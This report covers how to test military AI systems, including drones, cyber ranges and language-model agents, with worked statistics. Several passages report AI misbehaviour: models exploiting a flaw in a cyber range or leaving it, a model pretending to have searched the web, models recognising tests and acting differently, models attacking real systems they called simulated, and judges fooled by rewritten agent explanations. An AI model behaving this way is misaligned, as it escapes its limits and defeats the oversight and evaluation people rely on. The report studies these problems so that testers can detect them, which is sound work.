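Designed experiments let testers estimate how much each condition matters at the settings tested. Between those settings, testers have to interpolate, and the Pentagon's research office, USD(R&E), warns that machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in their input. Good results at flight heights of 50 and 100 metres may therefore predict performance at 75 metres poorly.

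### Searching near the boundary of failure

The Department of Defense recommends using simulation to find regions where performance changes quickly, and then running live tests there. Suppose the drone finds the vehicle when the jammer is 1,600 metres away and fails when it is next to the jammer. Testers next fly the drone with the jammer 800 metres away. If it succeeds, they try 400, and if it fails, 1,200. Each flight halves the range where the boundary could lie, so five flights narrow it to 50 metres, while testing every 50 metres would take 31 flights.

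This works if the drone always fails inside a certain distance and always succeeds outside it. In practice it will sometimes succeed near the boundary, so testers should repeat the last few distances. They can also let a program choose each flight, dividing flights between regions they know little about and those that look most promising. Lanus and colleagues note that this approach needs fewer tests but relies on physical laws or earlier experience to justify claims about untested regions.

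DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, official guidance from the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, calls for stressing a system at least to the limits of its mission, and some systems beyond them. Testers can also cause failures on purpose, for example by sending the drone corrupted messages to see whether it lands safely or keeps flying with bad data.

A platoon leader can learn from a boundary search that the drone is unreliable within 300 metres of a certain jammer, but the search can't provide a failure rate, because the testers deliberately chose difficult flights.

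### Flights kept back

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires testers to withhold a set of test data from the developers and to include examples unlike the training data. Testers must also document unexpected outcomes and measure how often the system performs unintended tasks. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until procedures for them mature, even though such systems are among the most likely to surprise their testers.

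For the drone, testers could choose the last 25 flights at random from the missions the platoon expects, without telling the developers which ones. A kind of surprise that occurs in one mission out of 20 has a 72 per cent chance of appearing at least once in these flights, but one that occurs in one mission out of 100 has only a 22 per cent chance.

Of the three groups, only the withheld flights can be used to estimate how often the drone will succeed on such missions. Using some of them to investigate an odd result from the earlier flights can be worthwhile, but flights chosen for that reason no longer count towards the rate. Once developers have corrected the software in response to the withheld flights, testers need new ones for the next version.

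### What a clean record allows

If the drone fails in a share *p* of its flights, the chance that *n* independent flights all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* flights without a failure, testers usually rule out values of *p* for which this chance is below 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

| Flights without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
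|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A team that flies ten demonstrations without a failure has therefore not ruled out a drone that fails one time in four. The bound also assumes that the team reports every flight. A drone that fails in 10 per cent of flights has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten in a row without a failure. If the team may start again after a failure and discard the earlier flights as false starts, it has a 72 per cent chance of getting ten successful flights in a row within three attempts.

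When there are some failures, testers need a range with both a lower and an upper bound. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. The method used in the robotics paper *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a slightly different range, 11 to 60 per cent. With either method, ten runs leave the true rate very uncertain.

Claude Mythos Preview got this result on the 32-step cyber range, finishing three of ten runs. The later version finished six of ten, which The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also reports. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37 per cent of the time. AISI also reported that the earlier version completed 22 steps on average. Counting steps gives more information about each run than recording only success or failure,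 although the steps differ in difficulty.

Detecting a small difference between two systems takes far more runs than detecting a large one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, gives a figure of about 356 independent trials per system to distinguish a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent.

Trials are often not independent. Ten flights on one day share the same weather, crew and batteries. If flights on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, then 60 flights over six days carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. If none failed, the results would allow a failure rate of up to about 13 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for 60 independent flights. The number of available participants also limits the sample. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that tests of most systems can get tens of human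 participants at best. If 20 soldiers fly ten searches each, the 200 searches still sample only 20 people.

### How an opponent breaks the average

Suppose the drone succeeds 98 per cent of the time in 95 per cent of conditions, and 20 per cent of the time in the other 5 per cent, when a strong jammer is nearby at dusk. Its average success rate is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 20, or about 94 per cent. An enemy who can create the bad conditions whenever the drone appears would reduce that rate to 20 per cent.

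More flights don't solve this problem. With 10,000 flights, testers would know the 94 per cent to within half a point, but it would still be the wrong number for a commander facing that enemy, because the average depends on how often each condition occurs in the testers' own plan. With few flights, they may not even notice the weakness. If they fly thirty times in randomly chosen conditions, they have a 21 per cent chance of missing the bad condition.

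Testers should therefore report results separately for each condition the enemy can influence. They can average over things that nobody controls, such as the wind, and then give the worst result among the enemy's options. If the enemy can wait for fog before moving the vehicle, fog is one of those options.

The worst result in a small test may be bad luck. Suppose a drone has a 90 per cent chance of success on every flight and flies five times in each of 20 conditions. There is an 82 per cent chance that at least one condition will show three successes or fewer. Testers should fly the condition that looked worst again and report only the new flights, because they chose it for its poor first results.

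### Stretching live flights with simulation

Simulated flights are cheap, but testers can't simply count them as live ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tried the equivalent on several real datasets, treating a model's predictions as measurements, and each time the resulting confidence interval missed the true value.

The paper's alternative is to use a small number of real measurements to correct the predictions. For the drone, testers fly some of the simulated missions again live, in the same conditions. For each pair they subtract the simulated result from the live one, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Then they calculate:

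estimated live success rate = simulated average + average of (live − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose 92 per cent of 10,000 simulated flights succeed. In 30 pairs of live and simulated flights, the results agree 29 times, and once the live drone fails where the simulated one succeeded. The correction is −1/30, or −3.3 percentage points, so the estimated live success rate is about 89 per cent.

The estimate improves because the differences between live and simulated results vary less than the live results do. If the true success rate is 90 per cent, 30 live flights alone give a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/30), or about 5.5 points. If live and simulated results disagree 2 per cent of the time, the correction has a standard error of about √(0.02/30), or 2.6 points, and the 10,000 simulated flights add almost no further error. Testers would need 135 live flights to get the same precision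 without the simulator.

But if the simulator and the live flights disagree more than about 9 per cent of the time, this method is less precise than using the 30 live flights alone. At 20 per cent, the standard error is 8.2 points. Thirty pairs are also too few to measure a disagreement rate of 2 per cent, because more than half the time they will include no disagreements. A careless analyst will then report no uncertainty, although the true rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent. Testers therefore need earlier data on how often the simulator disagrees, or a statistical method designed for small samples. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that its planning formulas became noticeably inaccurate with fewer than 20 real measurements.

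In practice, simulation has saved anywhere from none of the live trials to most of them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of additional simulated ones. They saved 20 to 25 per cent of the live trials when live and simulated scores had correlations of 0.59 and 0.72, and none when the correlation was close to zero. Adding simulated trials soon stopped helping, because they did not reduce the uncertainty in the difference between live and simulated scores. *Sim2Val* (2025) reports that, for self-driving cars at intersections, 138 paired runs were as informative as 807 live ones. The quantity measured was the distance to the nearest other vehicle, which the simulator predicted almost perfectly. Savings for a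 drone that has to recognise a hidden vehicle under jamming would probably be closer to those for the robot arm.

The pairs must also cover the conditions testers make claims about. Suppose the simulator shows 90 per cent success under both light and heavy jamming, while the real drone manages 90 per cent under light jamming but only 60 under heavy. If testers fly all their pairs under light jamming, the correction will be about zero. They will report 90 per cent for an equal mixture of light and heavy jamming when the true figure is 75, and the narrow margin of error will make the mistake look well supported. Badithela and colleagues avoid this by choosing the live trials at random from the same conditions as the simulated ones. That does not settle whether the simulator is accurate in conditions that no live flight can reproduce.

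### Repeatable runs and opponents who learn

Testers comparing two versions of the drone want both to face identical conditions. In a simulator, they can reuse the same random numbers, so that the same gust strikes both drones at the same moment. Suppose the old version succeeds in 80 of 100 simulated missions and the new one in 86. If each version flew its own random missions, the difference of 6 points would have a standard error of 5.3 points. If both flew the same missions and their results differed in only eight, the standard error would be 2.8 points. The reduction depends on how strongly the two versions' results are correlated, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows for an economic simulation.

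An opponent who remembers earlier runs makes this impossible. The opponent's learning also undermines the bound for a clean record, which assumes a constant failure rate. The jammer crew in the earlier example needed at most 60 flights to find the drone's one bad combination of settings. The first 59 flights could all be clean, which would seem to limit the failure rate to 5 per cent, and the crew could then make the drone fail every time.

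Testers can deal with this by running two kinds of series and keeping the results separate. They use a frozen series, in which opponents don't change, to compare versions, and an adaptive series, in which opponents may learn, to look for new weaknesses. In the adaptive series, they count each crew's whole attempt as one trial, because flights by the same crew depend on each other. If ten crews each spend a week on the drone and none defeats it, the table above gives an upper limit of 26 per cent for the share of similar crews that would succeed. When a crew finds a weakness, testers can script its attack and add it to the frozen series.

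The system under test can also learn. An AI agent that keeps notes between runs is in effect a different system by the tenth run, so testers need to reset its memory or report the runs in order. Even with a reset, results vary because an early choice affects what follows. Richard and colleagues advise running an agent repeatedly with the same version, tools and starting memory to measure this variation before looking for changes. They cite an analysis in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

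### What to record, and wins by the wrong route

The record of each run should include the times, inputs and configuration that make a result traceable, along with the starting memory, the random numbers, the actual conditions and every action. It should also give the order of the runs and the rule for ending the series. For software agents, testers can save every response the agent receives from models, tools and documents, and later replay the run with those responses. Richard and colleagues note that a replay reproduces only what the recorder captured. For the drone, the Department of Defense wants recordings of the sensor readings, the drone's internal picture of its surroundings and its decisions. These recordings help to distinguish a faulty camera from poor training or a coding error.

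Testers should decide how they will score runs before they see any. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a robotics protocol in which researchers write the success criteria first, someone else scores the runs, and reports give counts instead of percentages. A count such as "three of ten" shows readers how small the test was, which a percentage alone leaves out.

The result alone doesn't show how a system succeeded. Suppose the drone finds the right vehicle in ten flights out of ten. Range staff have fitted that vehicle with a tracking antenna so they know its true position, and no other vehicle in the mock town has one. The drone's recordings show that it has been heading for the antenna, which won't be there in war. Testers can confirm that the drone relies on the antenna by putting antennas on the other vehicles.

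Some unplanned routes are valid. If the drone leaves the town and waits for the vehicle on the only road out, it could do the same in war. Testers should count that as a mission success but leave it out of the score for searching streets. Similarly, an attacker on a cyber range who uses a forgotten password has found a realistic weakness, whether or not the builders planned it. But when AISI's models got in through a misconfigured router on Zero Energy, they were exploiting a flaw in the range itself, which doesn't count as a realistic weakness.

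Suppose a model reaches its goal in 8 of 20 runs, and the logs show that 3 of the 8 successes depended on a fault in the range. Counting all eight gives a success rate of 40 per cent. Counting the three as failures gives 25 per cent, but the model might have found another way in without the fault. The report should list 5 successes that didn't depend on the fault, 3 that did, and 12 failures. It should also say that the rate on a range without the fault would probably have been between 25 and 40 per cent, before allowing for the small number of runs. Testers should then repair the fault and repeat the affected runs. If a model succeeds by leaving the range, the report should list that run separately, and testers should file an incident report.

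Testers have to find these cases, and the log of one long run can be too much for a person to read. Another AI model can sort the logs, but Richard and colleagues report that such judges are easy to mislead. In one experiment, rewriting an agent's explanations without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Testers should therefore begin with simple searches of the recorded actions, such as a list of every machine the agent connected to, and use AI judges to decide which runs people should read first. If only a few runs succeed, people should read all of them in full, since wrongly counting a run as a success distorts the result most.

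## Checking the range against the field

Even a large and well-chosen set of flights shows only what the drone does on the range. To learn whether it will do the same in a real town, testers have to compare the range with the field. Validation means checking that a model or range matches reality well enough for a stated purpose, and accreditation is the official decision to rely on it for that purpose. Neither carries over automatically to other purposes, because a simulator can be good enough for one question about the drone and useless for another.

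### Validation step by step

Testers begin by stating the intended use. The drone's simulator, for example, might be used to estimate how often this version of the drone finds a parked vehicle by day under three named types of jammer, to within five percentage points. As with any pass mark, testers have to include the permitted error in the statement before anyone sees the results. Engineers at self-driving companies also judge simulators by purpose. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), they described simulations that are adequate for testing how a car plans its movements but unsuitable for testing what its sensors detect.

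Next, testers gather real data that the simulator's builders haven't used. Builders normally adjust a simulator until it reproduces recordings of real flights, so its agreement with those recordings proves little. A fair comparison needs flights from another month and preferably another town. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of self-driving cars and records separately the real data used to build a simulation and the real data used to check it.

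Then testers measure the gap. An average can hide most of it, as in this invented comparison of 100 missions, each flown once in the simulator and once live:

| | Real drone succeeds | Real drone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone succeeds | 80 | 10 |
| Simulated drone fails | 8 | 2 |

The simulated drone succeeds 90 times and the real one 88 times, but the simulator reproduces only two of the twelve real failures, and eight of its own ten failures don't happen in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues use "false confidence" for real failures that a simulator misses and "false alarm" for simulated failures that don't occur in reality. This simulator would be adequate for estimating the average success rate, but engineers who used it to look for weaknesses would spend most of their time on faults that the real drone doesn't have.

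The comparison lets testers set limits on the simulator's use. They might recommend it for comparing versions of the route-planning software in daylight, and rule it out for measuring recognition or for any flight below 30 metres. The accrediting official then accepts or narrows those limits. That official should be the person responsible for the decision that depends on the results, because the simulator's builders have an interest in seeing it used.

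Testers have to repeat the comparison whenever the simulator, the drone or the planned surroundings change. Simulated shadows that did not affect the old camera may cause errors with a new one, even if the simulator is unchanged. Programmes also lose earlier checks by accident. The National Academies' *Digital Infrastructure Needs for Operational Testing* (2021) reports that programmes too often rebuild their models from scratch when a weapon enters testing, with little connection to the designers' models.

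### Accurate parts, misleading whole

Engineers may check the simulated camera, radio link and autopilot separately and find that each reacts within a tenth of a second of the real one. If all three are a tenth of a second too quick, the simulated drone reacts 0.3 seconds sooner than the real drone. At 15 metres a second, the real drone flies 4.5 metres further before it turns, which may be enough to hit a wall. Errors can also build up, because each movement changes what the camera sees next.

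Few researchers check the whole chain from sensing to behavior. Only 61 of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review reported more than one kind of measurement, such as what the sensors detected and how safely the car drove. Even those measurements don't show which differences between the range and the field would turn a pass into a fail.

One experiment did compare the same vehicle under four test methods. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, and drove it around obstacles on indoor tracks. They ran hundreds of matched tests with two kinds of driving software:

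- Everything was simulated. This understated how much the real car's behaviour varies.
- The real car moved, but its software received simulated images. The motion became more realistic, but the car's view of the track did not.
- The real car moved, and a computer drew simulated objects into its real camera images. This came closest to real driving and reproduced real failures that the other two methods missed.
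- Everything was real.

Differences in what the car saw affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. The third method could also help drone testers, since it puts a simulated lorry in front of a real camera. But the car drove indoors, in rooms a few metres across, with nobody trying to mislead it, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for a drone flying over a town where signals are jammed.

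Parts can also interact in ways that no test of a single part would reveal. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe output from each of two AI models less than 3 per cent of the time, but 43 per cent of the time when they used both together.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

A range can also have the right parts in the wrong proportions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

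The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had focused on generic threats rather than on the threats in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

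A Defense Science Board task force found in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at targets that the Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, testers watching aircraft make 50 passes on a range would have a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing the mistake, but it would happen about four times over 41,000 sorties. Even with real radar, software and aircraft, the range result would mislead a commander about how the system performs in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

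Unrealistic training conditions therefore contributed to the loss of the Tornado, but they were not the only cause. The battery was also waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture, and the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The task force pointed out that the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises. Those exercises were realistic enough to expose the problem, but the people responsible had not fixed it. Neither review quantifies how much each cause contributed, and both deal much more with training, procedures and equipment than with the tests the Patriot had passed before it entered service.

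### Predicting a result before it happens

A simple way to test whether a range is representative is to use it to predict a live result, write the prediction down and then run the live test. The National Academies describe this as the classical use of simulation in weapons testing. A more precise prediction makes the test more demanding. Suppose the simulator gives the drone a 70 per cent chance of finding the vehicle, and the platoon then flies 20 live searches. If the simulator is right, the drone will almost certainly find the vehicle between 10 and 18 times. Six finds would refute the prediction. Thirteen finds would be consistent with it, but a drone with a true rate of 55 per cent would also get 10 to 18 finds three times in four. Testers learn more by predicting results in conditions where they think the simulator is most likely to be wrong.

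Comparing range results with later service is a tougher test, because nobody controls the conditions in service. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, reports an unusually detailed comparison of this kind. The researchers took real conversations between users and an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, used the counts to forecast how often each would occur after release, and later checked the forecasts against real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

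When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were right about the direction 92 per cent of the time. An older kind of test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54 per cent of the time on the same categories. But for GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before looking at the results, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The method's worst error was for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

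To find the source of the errors, the researchers then ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of service. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test setup and the real service, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging for range builders, who can correct a faulty setup, but ChatGPT's users weren't trying to make the forecasts fail, as a jammer crew would be.

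When Williams and colleagues started from older public conversations, collected in 2023 and 2024, the average error of their forecasts rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, though the forecasts still had some value. The method also misses rare disasters, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Telling the range from reality

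Testers can also ask people or programs to distinguish the range from the real environment. On a cyber range, they might give red teamers recordings from a real office network and from its copy, without saying which is which. If the red teamers do no better than chance, the copy has passed, though a small trial is weak evidence. Ten correct guesses out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. The red teamers' comments are often more useful than the score, because in them they can explain what gave the copy away.

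Williams and colleagues did something similar with AI coding agents. These agents read files, run programs and send requests over networks, and testers can't let an unreleased model do that on live systems, so a second model simulated the responses. A third model, acting as judge, saw one real and one simulated ending to the same piece of work and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code from the right date, past responses to similar requests and read-only access to network services, the share rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A better judge might still find differences.

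Small defects can reveal that an environment is simulated. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes AI agents that noticed placeholder names, sensor clocks that started at zero and two successive readings with the same timestamp. After the researchers corrected these defects, the agents stopped calling their surroundings simulated in their written reports, but their private reasoning showed that the simulation was less convincing than the reports suggested.

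### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it in AI models by showing a model a record of a conversation or task and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. They report the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

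In 2025 Needham and colleagues tried this on nine leading models with 1,000 records. The best reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model had worked as an agent. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on 746 newer records and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Small differences between models or studies are weak evidence, because Li and colleagues found that scores depend on which model produced the "real" conversations, and that a question that works well with one model can do little better than chance with another.

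Standard safety and ability tests are especially easy to recognise. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of them as tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Because the models in these studies are asked directly, the results show what they can recognise but not what they notice while working. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could also separate tests from real use without questioning the models, by reading the internal activity of six open-weight models, with scores above 0.7.

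It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models control a simulated robot, found that models voiced suspicion in 6 per cent of the hazardous tasks they carried out step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the cases where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, a test that the model always recognised would show a rate of 24 per cent when the rate in real use was 39 per cent. But the model may have suspected a test more often in easier cases. In another example, a model decided it was probably being evaluated, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved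 much as they otherwise would.

A model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual, while one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, because nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, saw signs of both when they recreated one of the July 2026 incidents. Because awareness can shift results in either direction, testers can't correct for it by adding a few points to every failure rate. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of part of the analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In at least one other case, an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

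*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognizing a test because the environment is unrealistic and recognizing it because of the task itself. Making the environment more realistic addresses only the first. Even with real tools, real instructions and sensible timestamps, a model may suspect a test if the task conspicuously invites it to break a rule.

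### Taking the real world for a test

Mistaking real use for a test is more dangerous for bystanders than mistaking a test for real use. In Williams and colleagues' study, the model that judged conversations classed 5.38 per cent of real ones as tests. Many of these came from users who were casually trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork, so the mistake was understandable and mostly harmless. The same mistake was harmful in the 2026 incidents, in which models attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often inferred that the owner of some software was simulated because the owner's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants have the same file.

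This error also affects how testers should read a bad result. If a model correctly says it is in a simulation and then does harm, its developer may argue that it would never do so in reality. Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating the harm as important evidence anyway, because models have also said this when it was false. The developer's argument works only if the model can reliably tell simulation from reality. A good result from a model that recognised the test is also weak evidence, since it may show only how the model behaves when it believes it is being watched. Anthropic says that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its incidents, and that building evaluations representative of real use remains an open research problem.

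### Why evidence expires

Even a perfect match between range and field lasts only until one of them changes. After a software update, testers can sometimes show that certain parts are unchanged and keep the results for those, but retraining an image-recognition program even once can change its response to every image.

An enemy can make a drone's test results obsolete even if the drone hasn't changed. If jammer crews change their method in the summer, a good score from the spring doesn't reliably predict how the drone will perform in the autumn. The same is true of a cyber weapon's results once its target has been patched.

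Systems that learn or keep records can change without an update or a new enemy. Richard and colleagues give the example of an AI system that maintains a picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with the observations, and the officer who takes over can't tell them apart. The system's behaviour now depends on material that wasn't there during testing, but its version number is the same, so nothing in current practice prompts a retest. Freezing its memory would keep the old results valid but remove the ability the army bought it for.

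### Testing after acceptance

The Department of Defense expects that autonomous systems will need further testing after the armed forces accept them. One reason, according to its guidebook, is that many failures with severe consequences are very rare. The guidebook recommends continuous monitoring through recorded data and users' reports, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and red teams that attack the fielded system. It also notes that this work takes staff and computing resources for as long as the system is in use, that trials can disrupt operations, and that recorded data may reveal secrets.

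Monitoring needs a threshold for deciding when to retest. Suppose the drone succeeded in 90 per cent of searches when the army accepted it. Soldiers now report their results in batches of 20, and five or more failures trigger a retest. If the success rate hasn't changed, a batch will still trigger a retest about 4 per cent of the time, or roughly twice a year with weekly batches. If the rate has fallen to 70 per cent, a batch has a 76 per cent chance of triggering a retest, but if it has fallen only to 85 per cent, the chance is 17 per cent. A stricter threshold would catch smaller declines more often but also cause more retests of drones that haven't declined. To score each search, soldiers must also find out whether the vehicle was really there, which they often can't do in combat.

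Some monitors compare recent behaviour with a baseline they keep updating. If the drone gets two points worse every month and the alarm sounds only at a drop of five points from the month before, the alarm will never sound, although the drone will have lost 24 points in a year. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as the army accepted it and regularly giving it a sample of the inputs that the fielded system receives. Differences between the two show how far the fielded system has changed, but not whether the change was bad, since the system may have learned something useful about the enemy.

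A programme also needs rules for when a result lapses. They might look like this for the drone:

| What has changed | Which results lapse | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition software | Finding and identifying vehicles | Camera flights, then some complete missions |
| The enemy's jammers | Results under jamming | Flights against the new jamming |
| The drone's stored memory | Possibly all | A fixed set of missions, next to the frozen copy |
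| The simulator | Results that relied on it | Paired live and simulated flights |
| Nothing known, but a year has passed | The oldest results | A random sample of the original tests |

The last row matters because the other rules work only if somebody notices the change.

One objection to such rules is that they discourage improvement. If every update cancels a drone's accreditation, makers will save up their corrections and units will put off security patches, leaving the drone more vulnerable than a quick, lightly tested patch would. Medical device regulators approve a limited range of changes in advance, along with the checks each one requires, and Richard and colleagues think this approach could transfer. It suits predictable corrections but not an urgent response to a previously unseen jammer.

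Range slots and testers are also scarce, so a rule that requires more retests than anyone can run will soon lead to routine waivers. Richard and colleagues consider it an open question how much a system's behaviour must change before it should be revalidated, returned to an earlier version or withdrawn from service.

A unit under attack will not stop using its drones just because a test result has expired. Expiry could instead limit what commanders may do with them. They might still use the drones to look for vehicles, for example, but need a second source before firing at one. A named official would have to accept the remaining risk in writing, with a date by which testers must renew or withdraw the result.

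## What carries over from cyber ranges to military AI evaluation

Armed forces can afford frequent retests only if ranges are quick to set up and cheap to use. Cyber ranges come closest to this, so they are an obvious model for testing military AI. How much of the model carries over depends mainly on what the system under test acts on. An agent that defends a computer network deals only with software, which a cyber range can run unchanged. A drone operating in a town acts on the physical world, and a simulation of that town relies on equations for light, wind and radio waves and on guesses about how people behave, any of which can be wrong.

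Planning aids and command-and-control agents, which help commanders direct their forces, fall between these extremes. Suppose a planning aid recommends sending fuel to a battalion by the northern road. A range can run the aid with the maps, message systems and databases that a real headquarters uses, so testers can check that the order reached the right unit and that the bridge on the route can carry the lorries. To judge whether the enemy would have ambushed the convoy, they have to rely on a model of the enemy. The run therefore provides good evidence about the staff work but much weaker evidence about how the plan would fare in combat.

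### What resets and what doesn't

Automatic set-up and reset work on cyber ranges because everything a test changes is data, which a computer can restore quickly and with little effort. If a run takes an hour and a reset takes five minutes, twenty copies of the network running day and night allow about 440 runs a day. The drone's testers manage about ten flights a day because somebody has to fetch the drone, change its battery and repair any damage. The soldiers hiding the vehicle also remember earlier flights, so the testers can't fully reset the test.

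Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used this advantage when it built a range to compare AI security tools for large government networks. It designed the range around two national competitions. One used 100,000 samples of malicious software to test tools that protect individual computers. The other tested whether tools that monitor network traffic could detect break-ins of varying stealth on a busy business network. The engineers automated the experiments so that they could test every tool under identical conditions, and they measured running costs as well as detection.

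If a tool catches 90 per cent of 100,000 independent samples, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. At the same rate over 100 drone flights, it would be 3 points. But the engineers also had to make sure that tools could not recognise attacks from quirks of the set-up. If every attack on a range came from the same few addresses, for example, a tool could score well by learning the addresses, and a larger sample would reduce the standard error without correcting the inflated score.

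Testers who reset an AI agent must also decide how much accumulated memory it should start with. A planning aid restored to its first day may behave differently from one that has followed a campaign for three weeks. Testers can save the agent's memory after a day, a week and three weeks, and start some runs from each copy.

AI can also speed up the building of cyber ranges. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes ARCeR, a system that generates and deploys them from plain-language descriptions. The survey concludes that such tools save time but don't replace the experts who design scenarios.

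### Fidelity when nobody knows which details matter

Adjustable fidelity depends on knowing which parts of a test environment have to be exact. On a cyber range, engineers can usually list them by working back from the planned attack. Nobody can list them in advance for an image-recognition program, because it may rely on details that people ignore.

Testers can partly make up for this by experiment. If the drone finds the simulated vehicle equally often with detailed trees and with crude ones, they can keep the crude trees until developers retrain the program. Testers still need some live flights, because both kinds of simulated tree may differ from real trees in the same way.

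Britain has tested agents that defend military networks at two levels of fidelity. Its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has a six-phase blueprint for testing them, which the defence company QinetiQ developed and demonstrated. Three other organisations trained the agents, and QinetiQ evaluated them independently. It ran the agents in a simulation called PrimAITE, then moved the best one to a more realistic environment called PalisAIDE. Both environments imitated a military communications network with various users and two kinds of attacking agent.

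The evaluators scored the agents by how well the network's users could still carry out four missions. They compared normal operation, an attack without a defender, an attack with one, and a defender running without an attack. The last test matters because an agent that disconnects every suspicious computer may stop intruders and also stop the unit from working.

Comparing the two environments revealed gaps in how engineers had configured them and suggested that more varied training would make the agents more robust. This supports using less resource-intensive simulation for early work, but if PrimAITE ranked the agents wrongly, the one that would have done best in PalisAIDE was never tested there. Sending a second agent, chosen at random, would be an easy check. QinetiQ's summary gives no scores, and the company was judging a method it had developed itself. QinetiQ also says that the armed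 forces still need a framework for deciding when such an agent is good enough to accept.

### Shared scenarios and resident attackers

A library of ready-made mail servers and online shops is useful because most customers' networks contain them. Military scenarios can be reused too. *SCORPION Cyber Range* (2024) describes ICSTASY, a range developed with South Korea's Agency for Defense Development. It offers template scenarios, automated attackers and defenders, and automatic evaluation after each exercise.

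Reusing scenarios can make them less useful for testing AI, however, because developers may train their systems on them. Suppose a planning aid handles 95 per cent of the scenarios its developers have seen and 70 per cent of new ones. If the developers have seen a quarter of the library, the aid scores about 76 per cent. If they have seen three quarters, it scores about 89 per cent, although it is no better at new scenarios. A shared library therefore needs a secret section, and testers have to replace scenarios as they become known.

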